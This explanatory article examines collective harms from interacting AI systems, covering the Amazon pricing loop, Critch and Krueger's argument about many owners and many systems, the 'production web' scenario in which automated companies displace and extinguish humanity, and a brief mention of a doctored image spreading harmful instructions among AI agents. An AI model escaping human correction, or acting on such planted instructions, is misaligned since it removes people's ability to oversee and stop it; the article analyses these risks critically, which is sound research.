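# Collective harms from coupled AI systems in supply chains, electricity grids, healthcare and financial markets

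## What coupled AI systems are

Coupled AI systems are AI systems whose actions change the inputs other systems receive or the actions they can take. Two trading programs on one exchange are coupled because each one's sales change the price that the other uses as input. A shop's ordering software and its supplier's forecasting software are also coupled. Different organisations usually run such systems, and each organisation tests and corrects only its own. Researchers in AI safety, and lately some at central banks, argue that coupled systems can cause harm together even when each does what its operator wants, and that checking them one at a time will miss this harm. The problem matters most in supply chains, electricity grids, healthcare and financial markets, where automated systems already affect one another. Many of those systems are far simpler than current AI.

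### The $23.7 million textbook

In April 2011, two Amazon booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the higher of the two new-copy prices peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes the pattern behind the rise, which the biologist Michael Eisen found by repeatedly checking the page. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so after n rounds each price was about 1.268ⁿ times its starting level.

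The recorded prices fit this pattern. On the first day profnath's copy cost $1,730,045.91, and bordeebook's, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, cost $2,198,177.95, which is 1.270589 times as much to within a dollar. Ten more rounds of increases bring bordeebook's price to $23.7 million. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), quoting CNN, reports that Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, which is ten days, or one round a day. The starting price is unclear. If it was $100, reaching the peak would take about 52 rounds, so at the same pace the programs would have been raising prices for six weeks before Eisen's lab went looking for the book.

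Each rule made sense by itself. Sellers commonly price just below a rival, and *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes the *Financial Times* on third-party software that lets them stay, say, $1 below the competition. Bordeebook's rule looks odder because it guaranteed the higher price. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its customer ratings, which were far better than most sellers', to attract a buyer at a marked-up price before getting a copy from someone else.

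If a competitor kept its price fixed at $100, profnath's program would hold its price at $99.83 and bordeebook's would hold at $127.06. If two sellers both used profnath's rule, their prices would fall by about a third of one percent a round, taking some 200 rounds to halve. The runaway increase came from the combination of the two programs, and it happens whenever the product of the two multipliers is above 1.

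Neither program accounted for the feedback loop between them. Each used only the rival's price as input, with no rule to recognize that this price was a response to its own last change. The sellers could have discovered the loop, as Eisen did with a web browser, but they weren't checking. On 19 April someone finally noticed, and profnath's price dropped to $106.23. bordeebook's price followed it to $134.97, still 1.27 times as high.

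Both programs can be called faulty, because neither had what Eisen calls a "sanity check". But a $500 ceiling in either one would have stopped the climb, so its absence does not make one program more at fault than the other, and a seller of cheap textbooks who tested the program alone would have had little reason to add one. The stakes were tiny, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, mentions the episode in a footnote as amusing and harmless. Nor are two multiplications AI in any current sense. The case is still useful because everything in it is visible, which is rarely true of larger cases.

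### Terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or trades, rather than only giving answers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's AI Safety Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) require an agent to work in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result and repeats. They write about agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but acknowledge that rule-based automation also loops. The *owner* of a system is the organisation or person that deploys it and can change it or switch it off. Profnath owned one of the two systems that formed the loop on Amazon, and nobody owned both.

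Systems can be coupled without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another, even a file that both write to. *Tight coupling* is coupling with so little slack or delay that a fault spreads before anyone can step in, an idea central to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. The Amazon programs were loosely coupled, with a day between rounds, though the booksellers showed that slack helps only if someone is watching. The US stock market was tightly coupled in the flash crash of May 2010, when it lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

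In a *feedback loop*, a system's output changes its later input. Loops can steady a system or wreck it. According to *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, a system tends to settle when some influences amplify a change and others dampen it. If all of them amplify it, the change grows out of control, as in a nuclear chain reaction. In the Amazon case, nothing dampened the change until a person intervened.

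A *cascade* is a chain of failures in which each failed part overloads or misleads the next. It need not return to where it began. Hammond and colleagues produced a small cascade with language models. They took 100 news articles, had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each, and then had an older model, GPT-3.5, rewrite the articles repeatedly in different styles. GPT-3.5 could answer about 96% of the questions from the text at the start, but under 60% by the eighth rewrite. No single rewrite caused most of the drop. However, the same model did every rewrite, and one owner could have produced the same decline alone, so the experiment does not show that having separate systems matters.

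*Systemic risk* is the risk that a whole system, such as a market or a grid, stops working, and not just one part of it. The term comes from finance, as Darius and colleagues note, where it meant the collapse of an entire market or financial system. Some writers on AI use it much more broadly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) includes mass unemployment and the concentration of power. The narrower sense is more useful for grids and markets, where people can say fairly exactly what "stopped working" means. By that standard, the textbook episode posed no systemic risk, because Amazon kept selling books.

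The remaining term is *emergent*, which here describes an outcome that nobody could easily predict from the parts taken singly. Mogul used the word in roughly this way for computer networks and operating systems in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006). A stronger reading holds that even full knowledge of the parts would not be enough to predict the outcome. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (2011) separates the two, distinguishing complexity that is inherent in a changing system from "epistemic" complexity, which exists because people don't know enough about the components and how they connect. The complexity of the Amazon loop was entirely epistemic. Anyone who knew both multipliers could have forecast the price to the dollar, but the multipliers belonged to two different owners. In his slides *Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby asks whether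 such failures are emergent or merely unexpected. He answers "probably the latter" but still thinks it may be useful to treat them as a different kind of failure, which seems reasonable.

### How systems become coupled

Four routes account for most of the cases that researchers discuss. The examples in the table are illustrations, not recorded events.

| Route | What joins the systems | Illustration |
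|---|---|---|
| Shared model or supplier | Many owners rely on the same AI model, or on a few similar ones | Healthcare: dozens of hospitals buy one triage model, and it underrates the same rare condition in all of them |
| Shared information | Many systems act on the same signal | Financial markets: trading programs at separate firms all sell when one price index falls |
| One system's output as another's input | The second system treats what the first produced as fact | Supply chains: a retailer's software orders extra stock as a precaution, and the supplier's software records a rise in demand |
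| Shared resource | Many systems draw on something finite | Electricity grids: thousands of car chargers switch on in the same cheap hour and overload a local line |

In the textbook case, the systems were coupled by the third route, in both directions at once. Reid and colleagues' list of hazards of AI agents includes one closely related to each of the four routes. Real cases often combine routes. For example, the chargers in the last row share both a price signal and a power line.

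A shared model fits the definition of coupling less neatly than the other cases. Two hospitals with the same triage software have a common cause of error, but they may never affect each other. They become coupled in the strict sense when the errors affect something they share, such as the region's only specialist unit, where both send patients. Many owners relying on the same model, or on a few similar ones, is called *monoculture*, after the farming practice.

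### What a collective harm is not

A *collective harm* is a bad outcome that several systems produce together and that nobody can trace to a fault in one of them. The second condition is needed because a single faulty system with wide reach can hurt just as many people. If one company's billing software overcharges patients in 500 clinics, the harm is large but not collective, because it would be the same in each clinic if the other 499 did not exist. Hammond and colleagues apply a similar test to their whole survey, leaving out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. A practical version is to run each system against neighbours that do not respond to it. If the trouble persists, the system is at fault. The trouble with the booksellers' programs disappears under this test, so it counts as a collective harm.

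Showing that individual AI agents are not at fault is harder. *Institutional AI* (2026) states, "A collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default", and experiments have found that language models behave in ways in groups that they do not alone. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which is sympathetic to the claim, concedes that none of the studies it reviews established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. (*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system acts as the people it serves would want.) Such experiments are better evidence that interaction makes behaviour worse than that the individual agents had no faults.

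Deliberate attacks differ from accidents, although they often spread through the same channels. Hammond and colleagues describe work in which one doctored image, planted in a network of up to a million AI agents, spread harmful instructions from agent to agent through routine exchanges. This was a cascade, but one that someone started deliberately. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a mathematical study by two Federal Reserve researchers, treats a bad software update as a shock that arrives at a time no one chooses, whereas an attacker chooses the time, target and method. In their analysis, if an attacker's gain grows with the number of systems an attack can reach but the cost of mounting it does not, every new user of a shared model makes that model a better target.

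Many unrelated errors can also add up to a large total, but they are spread more evenly across cases than shared errors are. Suppose 1,000 systems each get 5% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, about 50 systems will be wrong on any given case, and the number will seldom fall outside the range from 36 to 64. Other systems, or people, can absorb that. Now suppose all 1,000 run the same model and fail on the same cases. All of them are then wrong on 5% of cases, and none is wrong on the rest. The average is still 50 per case. Each owner still has a system with a 5% error rate, which they may find acceptable, and their own tests would show no change. Nagaraj and Lee prove this more generally: adding agents reduces the risk from independent errors but leaves a minimum level of risk from whatever the agents have in common, however many there are.

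### Three kinds of evidence

The most relevant events involve modern AI, meaning systems that learn from data and especially language-model agents, but these events are hard to find. Reid and colleagues consulted banks, insurers, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that in mid-2026 organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Most agents either helped staff who could check the output or did narrow customer-facing jobs under strict limits. The consultation covered a selection of firms in a fast-changing market, so the finding may not hold for long.

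Events involving older automation are better documented, and the systems had real owners with money at stake, but it is unclear how far these events apply to language models. A language model setting prices might well refuse to list a textbook at $23 million, which a fixed multiplier cannot do. But Eisen worked out both booksellers' pricing rules to several digits from about a week of public prices, and nobody could do that for a language model.

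The rest are simulations and mathematical models. Researchers can use them to change the coupling while holding everything else constant, which is impossible in a real market. In one of the experiments by Hammond and colleagues, two copies of GPT-3.5 chose driving manoeuvres in described traffic scenes. The researchers had trained one copy on the American convention of pulling right for an ambulance and the other on a convention, which they attribute to India, of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Each copy followed the rule it had learned, so the failures clearly came from the combination of the two rules. But the researchers created that conflict deliberately, and the trials don't measure how often cars with opposite habits would meet on a real road. Purely mathematical work is even less informative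 about real conditions. Nagaraj and Lee's floor follows strictly from their assumptions, but the numbers they put into the model are illustrative, and they leave fitting it to data from actual markets as an open problem.

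## Critch and Krueger's argument about many owners and many systems

Before 2020, most technical work on the long-term safety of AI dealt with one AI system taking instructions from one person or company. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, reviewed five research agendas and judged that four of them did not directly address systems serving several parties. Andrew Critch, at Berkeley, and David Krueger, at the Mila institute in Montreal, wanted to sort AI research by its relevance to human extinction. They did not claim that extinction was likely, and they wrote that the AI systems of the time posed no such risk. They made a conceptual argument and did not study working systems. Critch was less reserved in a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, where he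 named the side effects of competition among many AI systems and their backers as the most likely source of existential risk.

The case for worrying about many systems runs across several chapters of the report. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Once one owner can hand important tasks to one powerful AI system, other people will want a share of that system or a copy of it. Soon there are many owners and many systems.
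2. The designers of each system worked on how it serves its own owner, so they have not allowed for what the systems do to one another.
3. The combined activity of the systems can amount to something that no single team built, and then nobody is in charge of making it safe.
4. That combined activity could grow until humanity cannot stop it.
5. Humans can live only in a narrow range of physical conditions. An unstoppable change to the planet that nobody has made safe will probably end outside that range.
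6. Nobody learns from extinction, so researchers should study the case of many owners and many systems before the world needs the results.

Most of the weight rests on the claim that combined activity could become unstoppable, and that claim also has the least behind it.

### From one owner to many

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, and they name each case by the number of human parties followed by the number of systems. A bookseller who uses one pricing program is engaged in single/single delegation. Adding a second program to order stock makes it single/multi. Several hospitals that jointly direct one triage system are engaged in multi/single delegation, and the two Amazon booksellers, with a program each, in multi/multi. A company counts as a single party if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch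 and Krueger leave open when a real institution meets that condition.

Critch and Krueger prefer "delegation" to "alignment" because "alignment" becomes ambiguous once there are several systems. It could mean that each system does what its own owner wants, or that all of them together do what people want. The booksellers' programs were more or less aligned in the first sense, since each followed its seller's rule, but not in the second.

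The argument begins with what Critch and Krueger call the *multiplicity thesis*, and they give four pathways to it. Outsiders will try to own or share control of any system powerful enough to affect them. The system's creators may also disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected it to work. Both pathways increase the number of human parties. The other two increase the number of systems, because the creators can make money by selling copies, and rival research groups will build their own versions once they have seen what is possible. These pathways are plausible, and most software spreads this way. But having many systems does not mean they are coupled, as Reid and colleagues' consultation showed.

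Critch and Krueger conclude from the multiplicity thesis that progress on single systems can do harm. Suppose researchers work out how to make one AI system serve one owner reliably. Companies then release several such systems to different owners, and the systems interact in ways that nobody has studied. The breakthrough was useful as research, because understanding one system helps with understanding many, but companies deployed it too early. Critch and Krueger therefore separate the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment, and argue that work on many systems has to keep pace with work on one.

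In a November 2020 follow-up post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch wrote that about half his motivation was the worry that single/single alignment is not enough. He also scored research areas out of ten for helpfulness, calling the scores entirely subjective. He gave accountability in machine learning an 8. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment, got only a 2, even though it is about many systems. He thought companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. Research on many systems can therefore also speed up the deployments that worry him.

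The same post includes a calculation about a million AI-related operations, any one of which could cause a disaster. To be even 55% sure that none of them will, one must be about 99.99994% sure of each, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't support the argument about coupling, because it treats the operations as independent. It shows only that large numbers are dangerous when a single failure is enough. If all million operations shared the same possible fault and were otherwise safe, the chance of avoiding disaster would rise from 55% to 99.99994%. Shared faults are worse than independent ones when the harm requires many failures at once, as in the earlier example of 1,000 systems running one model.

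### What "prepotent" means

Critch and Krueger's central term is *prepotent* AI. An AI technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if no group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if every member suddenly agreed that the group should. They name three abilities that might make a system prepotent: doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, copying itself faster than people can respond, and persuading nations to give up control of their resources.

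Critch and Krueger avoid the more familiar word "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A system could be unstoppable without most of those abilities. A virus can kill a large animal without being smarter, because it only has to get past the immune system. Critch and Krueger also think Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable assume something close to a rational agent with goals, and they want an argument that works without that assumption.

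Critch and Krueger define an "AI system" as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate and whether or not the same people made them. An economy of automated companies can therefore be prepotent even if each company would be easy to shut down. The argument depends on this definition to conclude that many systems together could cause human extinction.

Critch and Krueger use what they call the human fragility argument to explain why an unstoppable system would probably also be deadly. People need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperature and pressure, whereas machines already work under the sea and on Mars. Most large changes to the planet would leave at least one of those needs unmet. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be unlivable.

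The comparison proves less than it seems to, because nobody picks AI systems at random from all possible systems. Companies build them to sell things to people, who need breathable air. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the danger depends on the distribution from which the technology comes, that safety efforts shape this distribution, and that estimating the result is beyond their scope. The comparison is still a reason to put the burden of proof on whoever deploys such a system, but it isn't an estimate of how likely the system is to kill everyone.

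### Systems that nobody built as a whole

In Critch and Krueger's example of uncoordinated development, one research group, Group A, deploys a powerful AI system that manages machine-learning projects online. The system is not prepotent, because it lacks one key mental ability. Around the same time, a second group, Group B, publishes an open-source algorithm that supplies this ability. Group A's system finds the algorithm, uses it and becomes prepotent. Neither group is solely responsible for the result, and each had local reasons to carry on, much as countries do when they keep emitting carbon. Critch and Krueger warn that published algorithms and hardware could accumulate in this way as "AI pollution", and they call for assessments of what these could do in combination.

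This example illustrates divided responsibility well, but it is a poor example of collective harm because it ends with one dangerous system, which belongs to Group A. Group B contributed a part. An investigator could reasonably blame Group A for deploying a system that was free to install whatever it found on the internet. The example is therefore consistent with the view that these cases are always caused by a single system going wrong.

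In Critch and Krueger's scenario of a self-sustaining machine economy, idealistic people set up autonomous corporations, perhaps to make finance or supply chains more transparent. The corporations outcompete human institutions and spread to mining, oil drilling and forestry, until some combination of them can sustain and expand an economy without people. Humans then have nothing the corporations need and lose their leverage as trading partners. Critch and Krueger say this could make the machine economy as a whole prepotent. Its waste and use of resources would then threaten human life unless the leading corporations agreed to provide something like welfare and environmental protection for reasons other than profit.

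The last of the report's 29 research directions gives part of the reason why the corporations would stop dealing with people. It concerns "human-compatible equilibria", meaning economic roles in which nobody gains by replacing a person with a machine. People may be slower than software or make worse decisions, and they are also harder to verify. In some mathematical models, two programs that can read each other's code can prove that they will cooperate in a game where each would normally betray the other. A person can't offer that kind of proof, so machines might trade with other machines instead, even when people are honest and competent. Critch and Krueger suggest testing this step of the argument in experiments with computer models standing in for humans.

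People who have lost trade leverage over something may still be able to stop it. A government that has nothing to sell to a mining company can still cancel its licence, cut its power or send in the army. Critch and Krueger define a technology as prepotent only if it would survive unanimous human opposition. They point out that the internet has no owner and is not easy to shut down by legitimate means, and that switching off a system that distributes food may be politically impossible. These obstacles are real, but they come from dependence and disagreement, and a unanimous humanity could overcome them if it accepted the losses. Critch and Krueger also recognise, but set aside, a separate category in which people could prevent their extinction at every point but never do. The machine economy seems to fit that category better, at least in its early stages.

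### Whether people could coordinate in time

If the danger lies in disagreement and delay, much depends on how well people coordinate. Critch and Krueger first give the optimistic view that people who had reliable single/single systems (one AI system serving one owner) could work out how to use them together through ordinary politics, without new technical research. They cite two examples of successful coordination. Scientists discovered in 1973 that chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer, and by 1987 countries had signed the Montreal Protocol to ban them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy, created the internet's shared rules by what it calls "rough consensus and running code".

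The pessimistic view is based on the flash crash of 2010, in which competing firms' trading algorithms interacted, and on the First World War, when generals had machine guns and mustard gas but no tactics suited to them. Critch and Krueger add a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, or the fastest industries might ruin the environment before anyone responded.

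They don't decide between the two views. They conclude, as a value judgement, that it is wise to study multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. This modest conclusion would hold even if the optimists turned out to be right. Fourteen years was fast enough for the ozone layer because the damage built up slowly and the cause was one class of chemicals, but it would be too slow for a failure that runs its course in an afternoon.

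Speed is also central to an older dispute that Critch and Krueger cite but don't settle. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful the staff are. In a complex system, small faults combine in ways that operators can't foresee or follow, and tight coupling leaves them no time to step in. If AI makes the whole world complex and tightly coupled, Critch and Krueger write, Perrow's theory implies that people should expect catastrophic failures by default. On the other side of the dispute, social scientists including Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Todd LaPorte studied how *high-reliability organisations*, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, handle dangerous technology for very long periods with few serious accidents.

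The second literature gives less reason for optimism about multi/multi delegation than about a single AI company. An aircraft carrier has a captain, a crew that trains together and people with the authority to halt operations, whereas many owners with many systems have none of these. Air traffic control is a more hopeful precedent because it coordinates aircraft belonging to many airlines, but it relies on controllers who can see all the aircraft and give them orders. Perrow's theory doesn't settle the matter either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who applies the theory to a particular AI deployment still has to show which interactions are supposed to cause the accident.

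### The production web

Critch (2021) then described such interactions in a story, told in several versions, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In the first version, software makers sell a "management assistant" that reads a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the assistant can direct their staff without them. Companies that hold back from using it fall behind. The most automated companies close deals fastest, and those in materials, construction, property and utilities form a small economy with new factories that can make almost anything. Eventually these companies, which Critch calls the "production web", can supply one another without outside input.

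One of them then develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Waiting for human-run banks wastes time, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they need for audits. Lawyers can't make a case against the companies, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers and goods have become very cheap. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the machines are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

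All four versions of the story end in human extinction. In the second, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In the third, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with loose rules attract the companies and stricter countries give way. The fourth starts with trading software that uses a new digital currency, and by the start of the story's second year, automated factories are spreading across the planet.

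Critch calls this kind of process a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning that it tends towards the same result whichever participants carry out which steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. In the production web, competition keeps the process on course by rewarding faster producers and eliminating slower ones, including humans. Correcting or shutting down one company's AI might therefore change little, since a competitor would take its place. Critch recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and also reducing the competitive pressure. He considers both measures arguably necessary.

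The idea is useful, but the four versions are weak evidence for it because Critch wrote them all to reach the same ending. Evidence of robustness would have to come from a test that could have turned out differently, such as a simulation in which some runs end well. A reader called the post one of the most important on the subject but objected that Critch assumes too efficient an economy, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can revolt. Another reader thought the biggest problems do concern the goals of individual AI agents, a view close to that of the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy.

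The third version also shows the gap in the definition of prepotence. Governments in that version fail to shut down the companies because they would have to fight a civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them. Humanity is divided at that point, and nothing in the story suggests that a united humanity would fail.

### Harm for which no one in particular is responsible

Two years later Critch returned to the production web in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), written with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The paper classifies harms from AI to whole societies, first by whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If there is no such group, the harm belongs to Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". If there is one, the harm falls into one of five other types, depending on what the group's members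 expected and intended. These range from products with a bigger effect than expected to weapons used by states.

Critch and Russell put the 2010 flash crash in Type 1, alongside the production web and a smaller invented case that needs no technology beyond statistical prediction. Scientists release a free algorithm that predicts facts about people from public data. Employers use it to check whether an applicant is likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some turn to theft. Police use the same algorithm to choose suspects, and it points them to the unemployed. News of the arrests becomes new data, which makes the people arrested look even riskier. The result is a feedback loop between employers and police who may never have contacted one another. Critch and Russell don't estimate how strong such a loop would be.

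Critch and Russell classify harms only by accountability, which is a separate matter from coupling. In one of their examples, a chatbot persuades one person to spend lunch in Central Park, and that person has a pleasant walk. If a million copies persuade a million people on the same day, the park is unbearable. No single copy gave bad advice, so the crowding is a collective harm. But one team made the chatbot, so Critch and Russell discuss it under Type 2, impacts bigger than the makers expected. A regulator who looked only for harms without an accountable maker would miss this harm. In the story of Groups A and B, the reverse is true, and two groups share responsibility for one dangerous system.

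The classification also doesn't separate harms by severity, so Type 1 includes both a market crash followed by a recovery and human extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later classification of scenarios in which everyone dies, notes that Critch and Russell do not explicitly consider that outcome as a category.

### From a market crash to extinction

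A market crash and an extinction may both begin with interacting algorithms, but an extinction would require much more. The flash crash shows that competing firms' programs can together cause a sudden loss that none of the firms wanted. It involved older trading algorithms, not modern AI, and people were able to reverse the damage, as Critch and Russell acknowledge. They add that reversal might not always be possible with more powerful technology. That worry is reasonable, but the crash provides no evidence for it.

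Sienicki and Sienicki, in their analysis of October 2026, ask anyone who proposes a route to catastrophe to say what starts it, which connections carry it, which barriers fail and why the loss would be permanent. Each part needs its own evidence. They also write the total risk as a sum. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E a permanent outcome such as extinction or the lasting loss of human control, and Q the chance of avoiding every such outcome once C has happened. Then

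P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Critch and Krueger put no numbers into the formula, which is true by definition, but it still helps show what a precedent can support. The flash crash bears at most on P(C), the chance of a sudden disaster. The production web mainly concerns the last term. For most of that scenario nothing crashes, and people grow richer while they lose control. The flash crash showed that markets can collapse in minutes, which is little evidence about whether people would notice a pleasant decline over years. It is therefore a poor precedent for the production web, even though they are the best-known real event and the best-known scenario in this literature.

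Held to the four demands, the production web does well at the start and badly at the end.

| What a route to catastrophe must specify | Answer in the production web | Support |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Profitable management software | Plausible, and needs no malfunction |
| What carries it | Competition, and fast companies preferring to trade with each other | Plausible, if companies really adopt whatever is most efficient |
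| Which barriers fail | Audits, competition law and national regulation | Critch describes how each could fail but offers no test |
| Why the loss is permanent | Well-defended facilities that people cannot live without | Part of the story, with no separate argument |

Critch also described a "flash war", in which two countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons and promise to answer an attack with annihilation. A detector malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. This is not a collective harm in the strict sense, because an ordinary fault in one system triggers it. The mutual threat turns that fault into a catastrophe, and better detectors would make the war less likely without removing the threat. Critch says that the war could be called an accident, and that accidents and bad structures are compatible explanations.

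Critch and Krueger were writing about human survival, so applying their argument to hospitals and electricity grids extends it. The extension is fair, because they invite readers to judge for themselves where their ideas apply to lesser harms. The first three steps carry over well, since separate organisations already run and test these systems. The steps about unstoppable change and a dead planet, which are the least supported parts of the argument, are no longer needed, because the harm doesn't have to be permanent. A hospital, for example, can recover from a bad month.

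At this scale, an investigator must still identify a trigger, a path and a set of failed barriers. For the hospitals that share a triage model and send patients to the same specialist unit, the trigger might be an illness whose severity the model underestimates, and the path would be the late, sicker patients who all reach the unit together. The barriers would include spare beds in the unit and doctors who overrule the model. Sienicki and Sienicki add that simultaneous failures do not by themselves demonstrate a cascade. If a dozen hospitals misjudge the same kind of patient on the same day, that is evidence of a shared weakness. To show a cascade, an investigator would have to find a hospital that coped until another hospital's patients arrived.

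## How agents that serve their owners can leave everyone worse off

The strongest objection to the production web came from the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano, who argued in the comments under Critch's post that the automated companies in the story do not serve their owners. If they are right, the story describes ordinary faults in single systems, repeated across an economy, and the remedy is to build systems that do what their owners want.

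### Would aligned systems bargain their way out?

Kosoy thought the management assistants plainly failed to pursue the goals of the people using them. Christiano went through the story asking what an aligned system would do at each point. He questioned why a company that serves its shareholders would try to maximise production. An aligned automated chief executive would trade and invest as efficiently as any rival, and the shareholders would get the proceeds. When the directors could no longer tell whether the machines were serving people, it would explain the situation to them. When food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Because the ending is a disaster for every owner, every aligned system would have a reason to warn people and help them reach an agreement.

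Critch answered that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, when it is a matter of degree. The difference between 1 and 0.9999 matters over many multiplications, since 1 to the millionth power is still 1 but 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Like his earlier calculation about a million operations, this one treats failures as independent, which is a weakness in a model of risk. It also gives little support to his side of the dispute, because a million slightly unreliable decisions by one company's system would give the same tiny number. That is a reason to make single systems more reliable, as Christiano recommended.

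Critch's other reply is better because it explains how an aligned system could drift from its directors' wishes while following their instructions. At first the directors meet the automated chief executive regularly and correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the system to act without meeting them first. It warns them that its decisions will fit their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but none wants its company to be the only slow one. The boards fail to strike a deal, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle.

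Christiano disagreed. To him, a system that keeps its owner content from day to day while moving further from what the owner really wants is a central example of misalignment. He also doubted that owners who spend money on human needs would fall behind so badly. If the average owner reinvests 99% of income, and one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs, Christiano estimated that the second owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, the fall is about a third. On either figure, this kind of competition is far too slow to force anyone to give up breathable air.

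Kosoy added that aligned systems could design the cooperation themselves. Even if the first ones cooperated badly, their owners could ask them to build successors that cooperated well. A system would also have a reason to make itself more cooperative if it saw even a small chance that its peers would do the same. The problem of making many systems cooperate might then reduce to making one system serve one owner. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, applied similar reasoning to governments. He argued that honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of the United States, its main allies and China that they were about to die. By his figures, these countries produce about two-fifths of the world's economic output and have an even larger share of its AI and computing.

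Both sides made concessions. Kosoy had accepted from the start that systems aligned to different users could interact in ways that leave all the users worse off than they need be, and Critch said that this was what he meant. Christiano agreed that an aligned system is not automatically good at bargaining. Shulman agreed that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought it unlikely. Critch agreed that the companies in his story could be called misaligned and that keeping humans alive takes few resources in the long run, and said he should have made the failure to bargain more explicit. He still thought a new researcher would do more good by working on bargaining, because companies already have commercial reasons to make their products obey them. He guessed that there was at least a 10% chance this century that rival cultures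 would race each other into giving up control until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether coordination is worth the effort, which depends on the size of the harm. The objection is strong against a story that ends in extinction, since people will do almost anything to avoid that. It is weaker against small harms, such as a loss of $100 a day, which no government would hold a summit to prevent. Kosoy's solution also needs systems that can negotiate, and a pricing agent can't do that if it has no way to communicate with its rival. Reid and colleagues found that many of the agents in use in 2026 did narrow jobs under strict limits.

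### Ten farms and one reservoir

An invented example shows how aligned agents can produce a loss for every owner. Ten farms draw on the same underground reservoir, and each has an AI agent that runs its pumps. If all ten pump for the usual time, each farm makes $500 a day. An extra hour of pumping earns a farm another $100, but it lowers the water table, and this adds $20 to the daily costs of all ten farms, including the one that pumped. If k of the other nine farms run the extra hour, a farm's daily profit is

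without the extra hour: 500 − 20k

with the extra hour: 500 − 20k + 100 − 20 = 580 − 20k.

The extra hour is worth $80 to the owner whatever the others do, so an agent that serves its owner will run it. When all ten agents do so, k is 9 and each farm makes $400. Each agent earns its owner $80 and costs the other nine owners a total of $180. An owner who tested an agent while the neighbours kept to the usual time would have seen profit rise from $500 to $580 and been pleased with the agent.

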